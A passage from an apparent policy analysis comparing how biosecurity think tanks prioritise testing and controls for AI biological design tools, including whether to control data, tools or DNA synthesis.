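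Audience can't explain every difference, since the Center for Health Security also writes for Congress and the executive branch but asked for compulsory tests when CNAS did not. The center also ranks harms differently from CSIS, which would affect how an agency spent a limited budget. If CAISI could afford to test design tools for only one capability, based on the center's priorities it would test whether they can make viruses more transmissible. An agency concerned mainly with terrorism in the next few years could reasonably test whether they can redesign toxins instead.

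The specialists also disagree with each other at times. The data controls that researchers at the Center for Health Security helped design were the least popular option in NTI's exercise, although Carter and Wheeler had called for a framework to manage new data. Their greater knowledge of biology did not settle whether to control the data, the tool or the DNA. The answer depends on how well each control would work against a real attacker, which none of the four has measured.
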